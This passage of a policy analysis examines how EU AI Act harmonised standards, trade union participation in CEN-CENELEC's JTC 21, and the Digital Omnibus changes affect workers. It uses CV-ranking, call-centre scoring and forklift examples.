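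Confidentiality is a weaker obstacle to disclosure than the campaign group suggested. The group quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The full sentence, which the Commission supplied, applies that restriction to people using meeting information that is not in the official minutes. The rule protects frank discussion, and as worded it would not stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a membership list with the members' consent.

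By April 2026 the European Ombudsman considered the Commission's role in overseeing the work largely clarified, but thought transparency was still unresolved. The Court had ruled on access to finished standards but left open whether the same public interest could cover agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's staff asked to meet Commission officials to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

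The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains her November finding of no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. Her mandate covers EU institutions, not private associations such as CEN and CENELEC, so the finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. Her suggestions for more transparency are not binding.

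### The replacement of Regulation 1025/2012

The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 would replace the regulation, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council still have to negotiate it. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence. Her organisation, OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software, welcomed the proposal.

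According to The Brussels Times, the Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. In March, before the proposal came out, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, held a hearing where a senior Commission official presented the revision as a core part of the EU's competitiveness strategy. The EESC's summary, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), lists both speed and the inclusion of stakeholders as possible improvements. These two aims conflict unless more money comes with them, because on a shorter timetable the ETUC would have to follow fewer standards or follow them less closely.

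Industry is divided on the reform. In *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), the German industry federation BDI wanted to preserve the strengths of the existing system and make targeted changes. Small firms have complaints closer to those of the unions. SMEunited, an association of small firms, warned that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). On 3 December it joined SBS and a builders' confederation in calling for stronger representation of small firms, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Small firms and unions would both gain from lower fees and more funding, but they may disagree about the standards themselves, because a small software company has to pay for every test that a union manages to add.

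BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes an alternative to the ETUC's demand for union participation in international drafting. The Commission could require in its request that a standard come exclusively from the European system. This would be easier to enforce than the ETUC's demand, since the EU can instruct CEN and CENELEC but has no authority over ISO. However, JTC 21 would have to do without international work that is already finished, and it is short of time and specialists.

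BEUC also wanted product laws to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion in interpreting them, and each new proposal to be checked to make sure it does not delegate lawmaking. Of these remedies, this one depends least on who sits on the committee. If the AI Act itself stated how a provider must treat a known disadvantage for people with career breaks, the maker of the CV-ranking tool would gain much less from sending an expert to JTC 21, and the ETUC would lose less by not sending one.

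## How far can a technical standard protect workers?

### Design and use

Giorgi's second argument is that technical standards cover only part of what happens at work. That limit would remain even if unions held half the seats on the committee that writes them. Standards set rules for designing and developing an AI system, but not for how an employer introduces and uses it. She attributes this to the AI Act's legal basis, a treaty article on the single market, which means the Act mainly regulates AI systems as products. She thinks the risk to workers depends on how an employer deploys a system, so she wants worker representatives to use their existing rights to information and consultation to examine both the system's introduction and the data selected for it.

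This argument applies only partly to the CV-ranking tool. If the provider trained it on hiring records that disadvantage people with career breaks, every employer that buys it gets the same fault, and few could detect it. A standard that requires the provider to test for the fault protects applicants to all 2,000 customers, whereas unions could hardly negotiate the same test with each employer.

A tool that scores current staff fits the argument much better. Suppose two call centres, each with 200 agents, buy the same software to score agents on call length, customer ratings and solved cases. This is also a high-risk system, because it evaluates workers' performance. One employer offers training to the 20 agents with the lowest scores, while the other dismisses the bottom 20 every quarter. The software meets the same standards in both workplaces. Greater accuracy might change which agents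 the second employer dismisses, but not the number.

| Subject | What a standard can require of the provider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Test whether some groups receive lower scores, and reduce the difference | Whether the employer should introduce the tool at all |
| Accuracy | Measure the errors and disclose them | Whether scores affect pay, shifts or dismissal |
| Logs | Enable the system to record each score and the software version | Whether a dismissed worker can see the records |
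| Human oversight | Explain a score and let a person override it | Who checks the scores, and how much time they have |
| Instructions for use | State the tool's purpose and limits | Whether the employer consults workers before buying it |

Human oversight depends on both the system's design and the time people have to check its output. A recruiter who has two hours to check the ranking of 400 applications can spend 18 seconds on each. Even if the provider has designed an excellent override function, the recruiter will rarely have time to find a reason to use it.

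Design and use are less separate than Giorgi suggests, because Article 26 requires employers to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions for the call-centre tool rule out dismissing workers based on a score alone, an employer that does so breaks the law. A standard could require instructions to address such uses, but a provider that restricts how employers may use its product risks losing their business to a competitor.

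Employers can also introduce bias, for instance through the cut-off score they choose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, now allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias. Sensitive data include trade union membership, so a union might hesitate to ask an employer to check.

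### Workers' rights under the AI Act

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. It does not require employers to discuss the decision or respond to objections. Recital 92 confirms that existing duties to inform and consult workers remain in force, including those under a 2002 EU directive. The value of the notice therefore varies by country. It can start a negotiation where representatives have strong consultation rights, but elsewhere it may only tell workers that the system will be used.

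Job applicants are not yet workers, so Article 26(7) does little for the people the CV-ranking tool assesses. Other provisions entitle them to know that an employer is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them, and to receive an explanation of its role if the decision seriously affects them.

Some workers may never receive the notice, because the exemption for older systems covers "operators", a term that includes employers as well as providers. A private employer that buys the CV-ranking tool in 2030 does not have to give notice under the AI Act if the first copy of that model went on the market before December 2027 and the model's design has not changed significantly. The employer's duties under national consultation law still apply.

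The employer must also assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 26. Workers have no right to choose who oversees the system. Under Article 2(11), the EU and its member states may still adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and may encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements.

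Ponce Del Castillo (2024), in *The EU's AI Act*, proposed that unions actively use these provisions. Representatives who receive notice can ask to join the risk assessment. Trained employees could help oversee a system, since they can recognise when it behaves unexpectedly or when the employer uses it for the wrong purpose. Unions could also press for better training and jointly written codes of conduct, and take part in standard-setting through the ETUC. Ponce Del Castillo saw Article 2(11) as an opportunity to propose a separate EU law on AI at work.

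Most of these proposals depend on the employer's cooperation or on national law. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight but does not require a union representative to be involved. The Omnibus has also weakened the provision on training. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

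Newer ETUI work connects standards more closely with bargaining. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *Governing Artificial intelligence in the Higher Education Sector*, treats harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 as a "governance toolkit" for universities. She wants unions to request documents on a system's functions and risks during procurement, and to take part in audits after the system is introduced. She also suggests a contract clause that excludes emotion recognition. Her 2020 policy brief presented standards mainly as a form of self-regulation that unions should distrust.

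A standard can probably help a union most during procurement. If the standard requires the maker of a call-centre tool to test for bias, the union knows which results to ask for before the employer signs the contract. The union should be more careful with ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has rejected as a basis for compliance.

A collective agreement can then settle what the standard leaves open. It could forbid the call centre from dismissing anyone because of a score, or give agents the right to contest their scores. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), an overview by the EU agency for living and working conditions, found that collective agreements were beginning to cover AI. Workers without a collective agreement have to rely on legislation.

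EU legislation can regulate the use of AI directly. *Automated work and workers' rights* (Guglielmetti, 2024) describes how the Commission's proposal for a directive on platform work would bar platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. The proposal led to a directive in 2024, but most employees do not work for platforms. During the Omnibus negotiations, the ETUC called for the planned Quality Jobs Act to cover AI in all workplaces. Its demands, published by industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, included mandatory union involvement and a right to challenge and overturn automated decisions. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, concludes that the AI Act's product-safety approach does not adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers.

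### Opposing a standard while helping to write it

The ETUC's executive committee set out its policy in March 2024. In *Trade unions and the world of standardisation* (2024), the ETUC opposes new standards on workers' and union matters that legislation or collective agreements could address better. If the work goes ahead anyway, the ETUC takes part and tries to prevent conflicts with existing law and International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions, protect the unions' role in bargaining, and make the text "worker friendly".

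The resolution also calls for a "limit to standardisation" in Regulation 1025/2012, so that standards do not address social issues or fundamental rights. Read literally, this would rule out some of the ETUC's own work in JTC 21, where it has proposed more guidance on mitigating bias. A more workable limit would let standards specify how to look for discrimination but not how much of it is acceptable. The risk management draft, which includes methods for judging acceptable risk, would come close to exceeding that limit.

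The first half of the policy was tested when an ISO committee, TC 260, was considering a human resource management standard with guidance on risk management and the ethical use of technology in personnel work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Proposal for an ISO standard on AI in Human Resource Management*, the ETUC objected that the project would overlap with JTC 21's work and might set lower requirements that Europe could later adopt. The ETUC added that another international committee was already writing AI standards.

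In *Democracy must set the standard* (2024), a Social Europe article sponsored by the ETUC, the ETUC's deputy general secretary, Claes-Mikael Ståhl, made a more fundamental objection to ISO's plans. He argued that introducing AI at work means balancing the interests of management and workers, which is a political task. ISO has little democratic oversight, whereas governments, employers and workers are all represented in the ILO. He also warned that such standards could take over subjects that unions and employers should negotiate.

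ISO could have answered the complaint about lower requirements by copying the AI Act's rules, but Ståhl's objection would have remained, because a strict standard could still displace bargaining. If a union asked the call centre to negotiate over its scoring tool, management could reply that it already followed ISO guidance. The guidance would not remove any legal duty to negotiate, but it could make a refusal look reasonable.

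The ETUC may lend legitimacy to work it opposes when it joins a committee. Giorgi notes that when the Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies have to give it evidence that groups such as unions took part in the work. The ETUC's attendance can serve as that evidence even if the drafters reject all its comments.

The ETUC takes a pragmatic view. Ståhl acknowledges that unions are often outvoted, but considers their presence crucial because their members know the problems on the shop floor. In its May 2025 newsletter, the ETUC argued that unions need to help draft standards and also follow how workplaces apply them. industriAll Europe's *Trade unions in standardisation-setting* (2025) takes a similar position. The federation insists that standards should never deal with social issues, yet it belongs to the ETUC's task force on AI standards because it does not want companies'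 priorities to prevail.

This answer is convincing for the AI Act, since the Commission has ordered the standards and a union boycott would not stop them. It is less convincing for the ISO project, which no EU law required. Refusing to take part in that project might have helped national standards bodies see how controversial the subject was. For European drafts, the ETUC could take part and still record its opposition through its rarely used right of opinion.

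### Fundamental rights in the drafts

There is a serious case against keeping fundamental rights out of standards. In its original request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take account of the aim that AI systems be used in compliance with those rights. If the standards left them out, a provider would have detailed rules on cybersecurity but only general legal language on discrimination, and engineers would probably give more attention to the detailed rules.

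In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC signed an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026), the agency will advise on fundamental rights in JTC 21's work, join discussions and submit contributions. The agreement runs for an initial three years. Sirpa Rautio, the agency's director, said developers could prevent many risks by considering these rights while still building the technology.

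A standard can help detect discrimination in hiring. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the CV-ranking tool, and 200 of them have had career breaks. The tool shortlists 15% of the applicants without career breaks (120 of 800) but only 6% of those with them (12 of 200). A standard can require the provider to calculate this difference, look for its cause and document the response. Without such a test, a rejected applicant could not know that the difference existed.

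The calculation does not establish whether the employer has broken the law. Because women take more career breaks than men, a court might have to decide whether the tool indirectly discriminates by sex, and whether the employer had a good enough reason to use it. The answer depends on the job and the available alternatives, so a standard could not settle the question by setting one permitted percentage.

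Workers' rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects, are even harder to turn into a test. A provider can check its software for unequal results, but it cannot tell from the software whether the call centre consulted its staff. The case for including rights in standards is therefore strong for discrimination and privacy, but weak for the collective rights that matter most to unions.

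The agreement with FRA also came late for the drafts on risk management, which JTC 21 had just finalised, and on quality management, whose public enquiry was about to close. FRA had more opportunity to influence the drafts on bias and data quality, which were still in working groups.

### Machinery after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus created a different problem for workers who use machines with built-in AI. The AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules directly to AI safety components in machinery, but the Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to another part of the Act's Annex I, where very few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, quality management and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

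The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. An employer that introduces forklifts with AI-controlled emergency brakes will therefore not have to notify the drivers under the AI Act, unless the system is high-risk because it also monitors or evaluates them. EU health and safety law separately requires employers to consult workers about new technology.

Writing in Social Europe in August 2026, Ståhl and Romani of the ETUC objected to the change. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. They argue that the Omnibus replaced clear requirements with rules that do not yet exist, and that workers have no guarantee of equally strong protection. They want the Commission to act well before 2028 and to involve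 unions.

The phrase "two-year limbo" somewhat overstates what workers have lost so far. The AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply to machinery, and for AI in other products they now start on the same date. Forklift drivers will be worse off than other workers if the Commission misses that date or writes weaker requirements.

According to Ståhl and Romani, parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance as a way to make Europe more competitive, and the official reason for the change was to avoid duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. This is a reasonable aim for a company that already has to assess the whole machine.

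The ETUC replies that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. A recital in the Omnibus supports this, stating that the Act's requirements complement product legislation without duplicating it and that companies can combine the two sets of risk and quality procedures. Industry can still fairly object that it has two laws to interpret even if it combines the procedures. That objection would justify putting all the rules in one law, but not weakening them.

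The ETUC also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". Under the current definition, AI-controlled emergency braking should qualify, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Functions intended only to assist the user or improve efficiency do not count as safety functions. Because the manufacturer determines the intended purpose, it might be tempted to describe pedestrian detection as driver assistance. Such a system could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

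Until the EU has AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, which give a presumption of conformity with the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani accept that this provides some continuity but point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the legislation. The presumption will have little practical effect until the Commission adds the AI requirements.

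In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. EN 18286, the one AI Act standard already in force, would help the forklift's manufacturer organise its quality management, but not test whether the brakes respond when someone steps out from behind the boxes.
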